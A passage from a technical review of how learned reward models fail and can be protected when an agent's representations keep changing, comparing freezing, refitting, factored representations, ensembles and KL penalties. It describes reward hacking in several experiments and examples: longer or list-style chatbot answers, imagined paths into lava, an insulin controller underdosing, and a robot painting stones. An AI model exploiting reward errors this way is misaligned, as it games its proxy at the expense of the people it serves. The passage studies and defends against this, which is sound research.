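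Experiments on language models give each side some support. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. Earlier learning can therefore resolve an ambiguity that later training leaves open, as Millidge's argument needs, but it can do so in more than one way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for one model, a similar method had less effect as the tests became less like the training data. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models scored much the same whether they had trained on documents about aligned AI or misaligned AI. Neither experiment involved an agent that keeps revising its own concepts.

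### When the claim holds

| Condition | Status of the strong claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards fit several reward functions, and the agent must choose where they disagree, with no option it knows to be good | Holds in at least one possible world | The same data lead to the same choice in every such world |
| As above, but a known good option is always available | Fails for a rule that takes it | The agent never acts on the uncertain prediction |
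| The agent can choose any random mixture of actions, and any reversal counts as exploitation | Holds unless the reward model ranks all policies correctly or is indifferent between them | Two different directions always leave room for a reversal, though it may cost nothing |
| A fixed objective omits something valuable that can fall without a useful limit, and resources are scarce | Holds, with unlimited loss under the compactness condition | The agent keeps trading the omitted attribute for others |
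| Every prediction is accurate to within a small error, and the horizon is short | Fails for large losses | The loss is at most twice the error times the horizon |
| The reward model has found the relevant features and then keeps them fixed, and its data cover what the optimised policy visits | Fails for large losses | Prediction error bounds the loss |
| Features change but settle, with regular reward readings | Fails for lasting losses if the readings resolve each ambiguity | New mistakes eventually stop |
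| Features keep changing, reward readings are rare, and new options keep appearing | Unproved in general | The outcome depends on how often ambiguous splits occur and how well the agent resolves them |

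## Does it help to freeze the representation or refit the reward model?

Designers can try to protect a reward model from a changing representation by freezing the representation it uses, refitting the model on stored experience, refitting it on the agent's latest behaviour, or training the representation so that the model uses only the factors that matter. All four methods can prevent some prediction errors. But without new information about reward, none can determine whether the fruit robot should value "ripe" or "looks ripe" after the concept splits.

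### Freezing what the reward model reads

Some agents can't observe their reward once they are in use. A simulator can score a digging robot by tracking millions of soil particles, but nothing on the Moon could measure them. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) therefore trained DreamerV3 agents with rewards in simulation, then let them adapt to damage without rewards.

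Each agent first trained for 20 million steps while the simulator varied gravity, friction and other physical conditions. Orsula and colleagues then locked one wheel of a rover, disabled three of a spacecraft's twelve thrusters, and bent a robot arm's screwdriver by 15 degrees. From then on, they froze the encoder and the reward predictor. Of the world model, they trained only the part that predicts what happens next, by comparing its predicted codes with the codes the encoder produced from real observations, which requires no reward. The policy also trained, on imagined paths scored by the frozen reward predictor.

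Each agent had 60 minutes of simulated time to adapt, and Orsula and colleagues repeated each test three times. Agents that didn't adapt failed badly on all three tasks. The reward-free agents recovered quickly at first, but their performance then became erratic and declined, especially for the spacecraft and the screwdriver. They never did as well as agents that received the true reward.

The decline probably has to do with what the reward predictor reads. DreamerV3's latent state has two parts, a running memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$ for the current observation $x_t$:

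$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

The encoder $q$ and the reward predictor $p$ are frozen, but $f$ keeps learning, so $h_t$ can drift. The encoder takes $h_t$ as an input, so $z_t$ can drift too. Both are inputs to the reward predictor. Orsula and colleagues also think drift away from the original latent space is the likely cause, and they plan to try small add-on modules that limit how far the updates go.

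A stricter version would give the reward predictor its own frozen encoder that reads only observations. The same observation would then always receive the same predicted reward. But an imagined state comes with no observation, so the agent would have to generate the image it expects to see and encode that. This takes more computation and introduces more errors.

Freezing a readout without its inputs can fail completely. In Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, a DreamerV3 agent learned two small grid games in succession. Nijjer froze the policy network once it had mastered the first game and let the world model keep learning. In three runs, the agent's return on the first game, which has a maximum of about 1, ended at 0, 0 and 0.07. The frozen network was a policy and not a reward model, but it had the same problem of fixed weights on a moving code. When Nijjer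 froze the whole world model instead, the agent couldn't learn the second game, because its policy trains only on imagined paths and the frozen model could imagine only the first game. (This was a single run, which Nijjer stopped early.)

An agent with a frozen encoder and reward predictor also can't learn to associate reward with concepts it acquires later. If the fruit robot's frozen encoder detects ripeness from the skin alone, the predicted reward for a glossy unripe fruit stays at 1 no matter how many of them turn out to be worth nothing. If a part of the agent that is still learning, such as $h_t$, comes to represent "hard inside", the reward predictor's old weights determine how this affects the predicted reward, and those weights were never trained to predict a lower reward for hard fruit.

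This limitation didn't matter for the space robots. The damage changed how the rover moved, but its task was still to keep to a target velocity, and the frozen encoder could already represent velocity. Freezing is reasonable when the designers know that the encoder already represents the concepts relevant to reward, but it is a poor choice when they expect the agent to keep discovering new ones.

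### Refitting on stored experience

As the rotated fruit code showed, an agent that has kept its raw observations and their rewards can repair its reward model after a recoding. It also has to deal with the reward model's old predictions. Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and keep learning from them. When the reward is learned, each stored step includes the reward that the model predicted at the time.

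Suppose the fruit robot has 1,000 stored steps in which it picked up a red stone. Its reward model labelled the first 900 with a reward of 0.5, then learned that stones are worth 0 and labelled the last 100 correctly. A value function trained on the whole buffer will learn from an average reward of 0.45 for these steps, even though the reward model is now right.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by relabelling. The agent first explores without any reward, trying to reach as many different states as it can. A teacher then compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and the agent stores each pair with the teacher's answer. The agent refits the reward model on the stored comparisons, uses it to replace the predicted reward on every step in the buffer, and trains its policy and value function on the relabelled steps. It repeats the refitting, relabelling and training as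 the teacher makes new comparisons.

In most experiments, the teacher was a program that knew the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, the agents learned three simulated walking and running tasks as well as agents that received the true reward directly. Relabelling alone significantly improved performance on the hardest task, walking on four legs.

The inputs to PEBBLE's reward model are measured quantities, so they don't drift. The same cycle would work with a changing encoder if the agent stored its observations and not just their codes. But relabelling only applies the current reward model to old experience. If the model is wrong about stones, relabelling repeats the error for every stored stone. The corrections in PEBBLE come from the teacher, who keeps answering new questions about the agent's latest behaviour.

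An agent may also lose access to a reward that it is still supposed to pursue. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay in the middle of its lane after the sensor that scored this has failed. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this problem called CORE3. It trains a separate reward predictor for each objective, on top of a shared encoder. When a new task begins, CORE3 deletes the old experience and uses the old predictors to supply the missing rewards for new experience, so the agent keeps training on its earlier objectives.

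Li and colleagues prove that the loss from training on these predictions is at most twice the largest prediction error times the planning horizon, the same bound that holds for any reward model. The bound is hard to use here because the agent can't measure its prediction error in situations where it no longer gets a reward.

CORE3 was tested on sequences of five tasks in four environments, and each agent was scored on the range of trade-offs between objectives it could achieve. On average, CORE3 scored 293% higher than an agent that ignored its lost rewards. Against that same baseline, an agent that still received all the true rewards scored 296% higher, and CLEAR, an older method that stores and replays past experience, scored 122% higher. CORE3's lead over CLEAR came mostly from one environment, a hopping robot, and was much smaller in the other three.

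CORE3 saves memory by using its reward model in place of stored past rewards. But its shared encoder keeps learning while the old predictors stay fixed, so the predictors could get worse, as the frozen policy did in Nijjer's experiment. They evidently didn't get much worse in CORE3's experiments, perhaps because the robot's body and surroundings stayed the same and only the objectives changed. If they did, CORE3 would have no stored rewards to correct them with.

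In Nijjer's main experiment, the agent learned four grid games in succession while its world model, including the reward predictor, trained on a buffer that was never cleared. To measure how well the reward predictor still worked on an old game, Nijjer subtracted the average predicted reward at steps with no reward from the average at steps where the agent had succeeded. Nijjer had predicted in writing that this difference would shrink for some games. For the game the agent forgot most, the final difference was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times the original in the three runs, so the reward predictor had not forgotten it. The reward predictor also did not falsely predict reward for the policy's failed attempts after the policy's skill had decayed.

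The agent's old action preferences weakened under the new codes, which shows that the representation did drift during this time. The reward predictor stayed accurate because it kept training on old observations in their current code. This is good evidence that refitting on stored experience can keep a reward model accurate when the codes change, at least in small games.

The policy still deteriorated even though the reward predictor was accurate. On the game it forgot most, the agent's return fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, although it had needed at least 0.6 to move on to the next game. Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined paths. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but training the policy to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined paths, as scored by the reward and value predictors, worked in all three. When the agent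 practiced this way throughout training, it retained all four games in every run, and later all of a longer series of eight. The practice added about 15% to the computation for four games, and the added computation grows with the number of games.

Selecting the best imagined paths also led to an exploitable error. In one game, the agent could die by walking into lava, and episodes lasted only about ten steps. Nearly all the imagined paths, which were 15 steps long, therefore ended early. But the scoring rule went on counting predicted rewards and values for states after the end, where the world model had never trained. As a result, between 10% and 38% of the paths that the policy imitated had walked into lava. Nijjer's solution begins by counting each predicted reward only in proportion to the probability $p_t$ that the path gets that far:

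$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, p_t\, \hat r_t.$$

Any path that collects enough reward by this measure then ranks above every path that only has a high predicted value later. The second rule was needed because discounting rewards by the chance of survival had, on its own, made performance worse in longer games. Paths that reached the goal lost credit for it, while paths that wandered kept the value function's optimistic estimate. So even when refitting keeps the reward predictor accurate on everything in the buffer, search can reach imagined states outside the buffer where the predictor is wrong.

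Storing everything takes a lot of memory. Each of Nijjer's 64-by-64-pixel colour images takes up about 12 kilobytes, so the four-game runs involved roughly 1.6 to 3 gigabytes of uncompressed images. A robot that saved ten such images a second would accumulate almost 4 terabytes in a year, and real cameras produce far larger images.

The reward model needs only a small part of the buffer. If people have rated 50 situations, the agent can refit its reward model on 50 images, which take up 0.6 megabytes. The rest of the buffer stops the encoder from discarding old distinctions. When Nijjer trained agents on two games without replay, their return on the first fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27. An agent that rarely observes its reward can therefore store every rated observation, but it also needs some way to stop the encoder from merging them.

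Nijjer's tests used old games whose successes and failures were already in the buffer, so they didn't cover cases where a concept splits in two and the stored rewards fit both of the resulting concepts.

### Refitting on new behaviour

Even if the representation doesn't change, an agent that learns to score well will start to behave in ways that its reward model wasn't trained on. The designers can refit the reward model on this new behaviour, but they need labels for it. The methods below get these labels from very different sources.

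Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared a frozen reward model with one that kept learning. They started with 4,000 example answers from a strong language model, half written for adults and half for children. A simple classifier learned to tell these examples from the answers of the smaller model they were training, using eight features that included length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward for an answer was

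$$\hat r = \log D,$$

where $D$ is the classifier's probability that the answer is one of the examples. The more an answer resembled the examples, by the classifier's standard, the higher its reward.

In the frozen version, the classifier was fitted only once. It had learned to associate longer answers with the examples, so the model learned to write longer ones. The model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the examples averaged only 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more like the examples than the examples themselves. It scored a randomly chosen example above a randomly chosen answer only 7.6% of the time.

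The other version kept refitting the classifier against the model's recent answers. Average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the classifier scored the example higher than the model's answer about 54% of the time, close to chance. A language-model judge preferred this version's answers to those of the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the frozen version.

Most of that difference came from one feature, length. When Wiliński and colleagues removed it from the classifier's inputs, the frozen version won 83.7% of comparisons and the refitted version 84.6%. Refitting was useful because it closed the length shortcut. Designers who knew about the shortcut could have achieved almost the same result by deleting that input. The comparison also depends on the judge's preferences, including any about length.

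The classifier's labels recorded only whether each answer came from the stored examples or from the model, and no one rated the new answers. These labels are enough to correct behaviour that is clearly absent from the examples. If the fruit robot had recordings of people picking ripe red fruit, a classifier refitted on those recordings and the robot's own behaviour would soon distinguish painting stones from what people do. But if the robot then picked a ripe green fruit, the classifier would count this against green fruit too, because the robot picked it and not a person. The method pulls the agent back towards what the examples contain and gives no way to tell whether something outside them is good.

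Stored human judgements can also provide labels if they still apply to new output. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to decide which of two answers was better and explain why. A separate scoring model learned to score the explanations. For some pairs of answers, people had already written down the main strengths and weaknesses. Whenever a model produced a new explanation for one of these pairs, another language model checked how well it matched the human critique, and this gave the scoring model a new label.

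Wang and colleagues found that the scoring model's accuracy gradually fell during training when they fitted it only at the start, because the explanations changed. It stayed accurate when they updated it at every step. The whole method added 26% to the training time of a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% to that of a model with 32 billion.

These labels carry information about the new behaviour, because a written critique applies to explanations that didn't exist when its author wrote it. But the automatic check agreed with Wang and colleagues' own annotations in about 86% of a sample of only 49 cases, and a critique can't settle a question that its author never considered.

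New labels are least informative when they come from the reward model itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, which feeds the internal representations of the chatbot in training into its reward model. An added module combines them with the reward model's representation of the answer, and the chatbot's representations gain influence as training goes on. To keep up with changes in the chatbot, Huang and colleagues update this module and the final scoring layer at every step. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little compute.

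For each prompt, the chatbot writes several answers. R2M pairs the answer it scores highest with the one it scores lowest and, without any new human judgements, trains on the pair as if a person had preferred the higher-scoring answer. Another term in its training objective widens the differences between scores.

R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%, and the reward model's agreement with held-out preference labels from 72.3% to 78.6%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the chatbot's representations with random noise, the win rate fell to 26.4%, so the representations mattered. Training the scoring layer on its own choices without the representations gave a win rate of 31.8%. On a task of summarising forum posts, this simpler self-training reduced the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, whereas R2M raised it to 81.6%.

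The chatbot's representations probably helped because they contain information that the original reward model didn't use. The chatbot has learned a great deal from human writing, and Huang and colleagues found that its later layers represent answers with the same preference label more similarly than answers with different labels. This resembles Millidge's argument that a good representation can make the right concept easy to find. But using these representations only makes better use of existing knowledge, and it can't replace a reward reading where that knowledge is ambiguous.

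If two reward functions fit every label that people have given, the agent's own labels will be the same whichever function is true, so the agent can't use them to tell which one is. Self-labelling can also make a mistake worse. If the fruit robot predicts 0.6 for a red stone and 0.4 for a ripe green fruit, it will label the stone as the better choice and train itself to widen the gap.

A reward model that takes the chatbot's own representations as input has an additional risk of becoming less reliable, because the chatbot is learning to score well under it. This happened to the probe that Wong and colleagues tested, and Chu's reward correction worked slightly better with frozen representations. R2M's frequent updates may explain why it did better, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

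### Letting the reward model read only what matters

A reward model could ignore length, style and other distractions if its representation separated the factors that determine reward from everything else. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes CausalRM, a reward model for language models that tries to learn this separation from ordinary preference data.

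CausalRM splits the internal representation of an answer into two parts and predicts reward from the first part only. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold, which encourages the encoder to leave out anything not needed to predict reward. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original representation, which keeps the encoder from discarding information.

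One test planted a false clue in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers but only 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase came before 30% of both. Compared with a model trained on clean data, a standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on the main test sets, while CausalRM lost 1.7. On mathematical problems, CausalRM's average predicted reward also hardly varied with the length of the answer.

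CausalRM also withstood optimisation better. A language model trained against it got 74.0% of answers right on the main mathematics tests, compared with 67.8% when trained against a standard reward model. Training against InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split the code, lowered the language model's score from 66.9% to 48.0%. Yet InfoRM's accuracy on held-out preferences was 66.1%, barely lower than the standard model's 67.9%. As in the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, accuracy on a fixed test did little to predict the results of optimisation.

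The method's only evidence is preference labels, so it has no independent way to tell a cause from a clue. In the orchard where ripe fruit is always red and nothing else is, redness predicts reward perfectly, so the encoder has to remove it from the part that is supposed to be irrelevant. The two parts together must still describe the fruit, so redness ends up in the part the reward model uses. The planted phrase was an easier case because some rejected answers had it and some preferred answers lacked it. But it was still a useful clue during training, and the method's objective doesn't make it obvious why CausalRM relied on it so little. The limit on information probably explains part of this, since InfoRM lost only 4.0 points.

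These experiments trained the reward model once and then optimised a separate language model against it. They varied the answers and the test data but didn't let CausalRM's representation keep learning from new observations, so they didn't test whether the benefit would last in an agent that keeps learning.

A reward model that ignores an irrelevant factor can still come to depend on it when the code changes. Suppose the fruit robot's reward model has found the perfect separation and uses only ripeness, with weights of (1, 0). If the code then rotates from $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, the first number now represents redness with its sign reversed. The robot therefore predicts −1 for a ripe red fruit and 0 for an unripe green one.

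The robot could repair this by learning the separation again from stored fruit and rewards. This would also have a lasting advantage over ordinary refitting, because the robot could leave out new concepts that make no difference in the old data, and most of what an agent learns later has nothing to do with its reward. But relearning the separation can't determine whether the reward depends on "ripe" or "looks ripe", since both predict every old reward. The reward model may therefore use both, or whichever is easier to represent.

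### How the four designs compare

The table sets out what each design needs and how well it copes with recoding and with concept change.

| Design | New reward labels | Memory | Protection against recoding | Protection against concept change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reward model and what it reads | None | The frozen networks, but no old data | Strong if every input is frozen. In the space robots one input kept changing, and performance declined | Keeps old predictions, but can't attach reward to a new concept |
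| Refit on stored observations and rewards | None for recoding, but some for each split that the old rewards leave open | Every rated observation, plus enough other experience to stop the encoder from merging old distinctions | Strong in small games | Partial. Works if a stored reward happens to separate the new concepts |
| Refit on new behaviour | A steady supply, from people or from stored examples and critiques that still apply | The reference data and recent behaviour | Good if refitting keeps pace with the changes | As good as the labels. None are informative if the reward model supplies them itself |
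| Read only the relevant factors | None beyond the original preferences | The original labelled data, if the agent has to learn the separation again | None without retraining | Can exclude new concepts that old labels show to be irrelevant, but can't choose between two that both predict reward |

For most agents that rarely observe their reward, keeping the rated observations seems the best starting point. They are few, so they take little storage, and an old one can become more informative when the agent acquires a finer concept. Designers can also separate the relevant factors, and add labels for new behaviour when they can get them. Freezing makes more sense for an agent like the damaged rover, which has to relearn how to move but not what it is for.

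No combination of these methods removes the need for labels. In the linear model, each split that the old rewards don't resolve adds one unknown weight, which takes one suitable reading to determine. If the fruit robot forms a hundred such ambiguous concepts in a year, it needs about a hundred well-chosen readings that year, however much memory it has.

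## Can the agent be made cautious where its reward model is unreliable?

An agent that keeps forming concepts will often have to act before it gets a reading that settles what a new concept is worth. It can still avoid much of the damage if it treats doubtful predictions differently from reliable ones, for example by lowering the doubtful ones or asking for a reading before relying on them. It can also stay close to behaviour that has worked before, which doesn't require knowing which predictions are doubtful.

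### Marking down uncertain predictions

A common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several versions of it, called an ensemble, from different random starting weights. All of them fit the experienced rewards, but they may disagree elsewhere. A pessimistic agent scores each situation $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \text{mean of } \hat r_i(s) - k \times \text{spread of } \hat r_i(s),$$

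where $\hat r_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, the spread is the standard deviation, and $k$ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose the fruit robot trains five models on its two original rewards. In each model the weights on ripeness and redness sum to 1, but the weight on redness comes out at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. With $k = 2$, the scores are:

| | Mean | Spread | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
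| Ripe red fruit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ripe green fruit | 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 1 |
| Red stone | 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Painted stone (redness 5) | 2.5 | 1.41 | −0.33 | 0 |

The robot would paint stones if it chose by the mean, but it picks ripe red fruit when it chooses by the score. This result depends on $k$, because with $k = 1$ the painted stone would still have the highest score, 1.09. The robot also now avoids ripe green fruit, which does no harm while there is red fruit to pick but does a good deal of harm once there is none.

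Some designers use the lowest prediction instead, or subtract a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are limits or approximations of a single formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the rewards that the agent considers possible. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest prediction. For the painted stone, $\beta = 1$ gives 1.66 and $\beta = 0.25$ gives 0.90, so only the second setting keeps the robot picking fruit.

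### Plants, cacti and unfamiliar plants

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested pessimism on an agent that cannot observe its reward in part of its world. The agent is a simulated robot that waters plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering a plant, and −0.2 for watering the floor.

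In one version, the robot gets readings only in the left half of the room. The rewards it receives would also fit a world in which watering is bad on the right, so no policy is best in every world that fits them. The reward model still generalised from left to right, which was correct in this case. Its average squared error on the right was 1.004 times that on the left.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though its observations coded the two differently. They call this overgeneralisation and measure it by the same ratio of errors, which now exceeded two billion. The ratio is a poor measure of the mistake's size because it grows as the error on the left shrinks, and that error was almost zero. But the robot generalised in the same way in both rooms, and it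 could not have learned from its rewards which room it was in.

In the last version, cacti grew in both halves, so the robot could learn to leave them alone, and the right half also contained unfamiliar plants. Three numbers code each type: (1, 1, 0) for an ordinary plant and (0, 1, 1) for a cactus. If a linear reward model has to predict 1 for the ordinary plant and −1 for the cactus, the smallest weights that fit are (1, 0, −1). These predict a reward of 1 for an unfamiliar plant coded (1, 0, 0), −1 for (0, 0, 1), and 0 for the other three unfamiliar types. The actual reward model was a neural network, but the robot behaved much as these weights suggest, watering the (1, 0, 0) plants about four times per episode and the other unfamiliar types almost never.

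To make the robot cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models. They repeatedly drew ten of them and used either the average of the five lowest predictions or only the lowest one. The table gives the average number of waterings per episode in the right half.

| | Single model | Average of ten | Lowest five of ten | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
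| Unfamiliar (1, 0, 0) plants | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Most of the reduction came from using many models instead of one. Using the lowest of the ten models' estimates instead of their average reduced the watering of unfamiliar plants by a further 39% and of ordinary plants by 12%. The single-model figure for unfamiliar plants is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 8.0). The table counts waterings, not reward, so it shows that the robot became more careful but not that it did better. The robot's observations used a fixed, hand-made code, which made unfamiliar plants easy to tell from familiar ones.

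### When every model makes the same mistake

Early results for chatbots looked very good. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the true reward never declined when answers were scored by the ensemble's lowest prediction or with the variance penalty. Ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Scoring by the plain mean also helped, but with noisy labels the true reward eventually fell.

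Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same reward data. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles that shared their pretraining. On a summarisation task with best-of-$n$ sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

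Some errors remained even when the models in the ensemble were pretrained separately. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble trained to reward helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Every model in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble's estimates tend to be uncertain for borderline cases but can be far too confident for inputs unlike anything in training, where all the models may extrapolate in the same way.

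The fruit robot also fails this way if its encoder has merged ripeness and redness into one number that follows colour. Each of the five reward models then has a single weight, and the same reading sets that weight to 1 in all of them. All five predict 5 for the painted stone, so the spread is zero and changing $k$ has no effect.

Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't correct a mistake they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that as an ensemble of $n$ models grows, the result of optimising its average prediction approaches the result of optimising the average over all models that the same training could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The average over all possible models still includes any bias they share.

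This is a serious problem for an agent that keeps learning, because all its reward models will probably share one encoder. Sharing takes much less compute, and it can work. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one network with three separate output layers did about as well as three full reward models. But every output layer will miss whatever distinctions the shared encoder misses.

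Newer methods use other signs that a reward is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reward less weight when the models disagree with each other or when the human judges do, and reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid worlds. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each candidate answer's score in best-of-$n$ sampling. This works if the estimate is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. The ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues did not provide such an estimate.

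*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) bases its penalty on how far an answer's internal code lies from the codes of familiar answers. This measure would flag a stone with a redness of 5 even if every reward model gave it the same score. It would miss an ordinary red stone, which has the same merged code as a ripe red fruit. The measure also goes out of date when the representation drifts, unless the agent re-encodes its stored observations.

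### Asking when the answer would change a choice

Caution makes the robot give up ripe green fruit forever, when a single reading would show that it is worth picking. The question is which readings are worth asking for. Decision theory's answer is the value of information, which for one choice between options $a$ with rewards $r_a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r_a \mid \text{reading}]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r_a].$$

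The first term is the reward the agent expects if it sees the reading before choosing, and the second is the reward it expects if it doesn't. The agent should request the reading if the difference, added up over all the choices the reading would inform, exceeds the reward lost by asking.

Suppose the robot thinks reward is equally likely to track ripeness or redness, and it has to choose between a red stone and a ripe green fruit. Its expected reward is 0.5 without a reading and 1 with one, so the reading adds 0.5 per choice. If a ripe red fruit is also available, the reading adds nothing, because the robot should take that fruit either way. The robot is just as unsure about the stone in both cases, so a rule that takes readings wherever uncertainty is highest would waste some of them. If the robot were already 98% sure that reward tracks ripeness, a reading would add only 0.02 to each choice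 between the stone and the green fruit. If taking the reading reduced reward by 0.2, it would be worthwhile only if more than ten such choices lay ahead.

An agent with an ensemble can approximate this rule by checking which option each model would choose. If the options are a red stone and a ripe green fruit, two of the five models above prefer the fruit, two prefer the stone and one is indifferent, so the robot should ask. If a ripe red fruit is also available, all five prefer it. If the robot also has its can of paint, four of the five prefer the painted stone. A single reading of 0 for a painted stone would then set the weight on redness to 0 in every model.

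Choosing questions well saves more labels when informative situations are rarer. If one in fifty of the robot's finds distinguishes ripeness from redness, someone rating finds at random will need fifty ratings on average to reach one, whereas one well-chosen question is enough. Measured savings are smaller. In the maze experiment of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, questions aimed at points of disagreement left fewer than half as many wrong predictions as the same number of questions spread evenly, though the predictions were about movement, not reward.

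Mohammedalamen and Bowling also let their watering robot choose when to request a reading, with a penalty of 0.2 per request. Over a 100-step episode, requesting one at every step would add up to a penalty of 20, while perfect watering could earn at most about 21. A robot with a learned reward model soon stopped requesting readings and came close to the best possible score. One that recorded missing rewards as zeros kept requesting readings all the time. One that discarded every step without a reading requested one whenever it watered, because it could learn from watering only if it saw the result.

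An agent is right to stop asking when the world contains nothing new, but one that keeps forming concepts has to start asking again whenever a new distinction matters to a choice. In longer runs, the robot began asking again after about six million steps, but its performance was also declining, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that its networks were losing their ability to learn.

There are two other difficulties. If all the models share a mistake, they agree on the wrong option and the rule doesn't trigger a question. And if the agent can get a reading only by carrying out the plan, the reading comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. The agent could describe the plan to a person first, but the answer would then be that person's forecast, which may also be wrong. (Once the agent has a reliable answer, it still has to refit its reward model on it.)

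### Staying close to known behaviour

Designers can also limit the agent's search without estimating uncertainty at all, by penalising it for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ whose behaviour they already know. The usual objective for chatbots is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{with solution} \quad \pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda},$$

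where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the robot's reference policy picks ripe red fruit 99.9% of the time and paints a stone 0.1% of the time. The reward model predicts 1 for the fruit and 2.5 for the painted stone. With $\lambda = 1$, the optimised robot paints stones 0.4% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the figure is 29%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 99.97%. The penalty is therefore very sensitive to the ratio of the error to $\lambda$, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that the harm from reward errors grows exponentially with that ratio. (Heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty altogether.)

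The KL penalty can be weaker when it is combined with an ensemble of reward models. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Coste and colleagues, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimisation on their own, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

A KL penalty on actions is also weak when an agent acts over many steps, because small departures from the reference policy can add up. A policy with a 1% chance of departing at each step has a 63% chance of departing at least once in 100 steps, and one departure may lead to an unfamiliar state. In *Correlated Proxies*, an insulin pump controller whose reward includes the cost of insulin learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the simulated patient's glucose ends up far outside the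 healthy range.

The paper proposes a penalty on the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, which is the share of its time that a policy $\pi$ spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps discounted:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat r] - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right].$$

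The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ rises much faster than the KL divergence as behaviour becomes rarer under the reference policy. If the robot switches entirely to something the reference policy does one time in 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the square root of $\chi^2$ is 31.6. For something it does one time in a million, the figures are 13.8 and 1,000.

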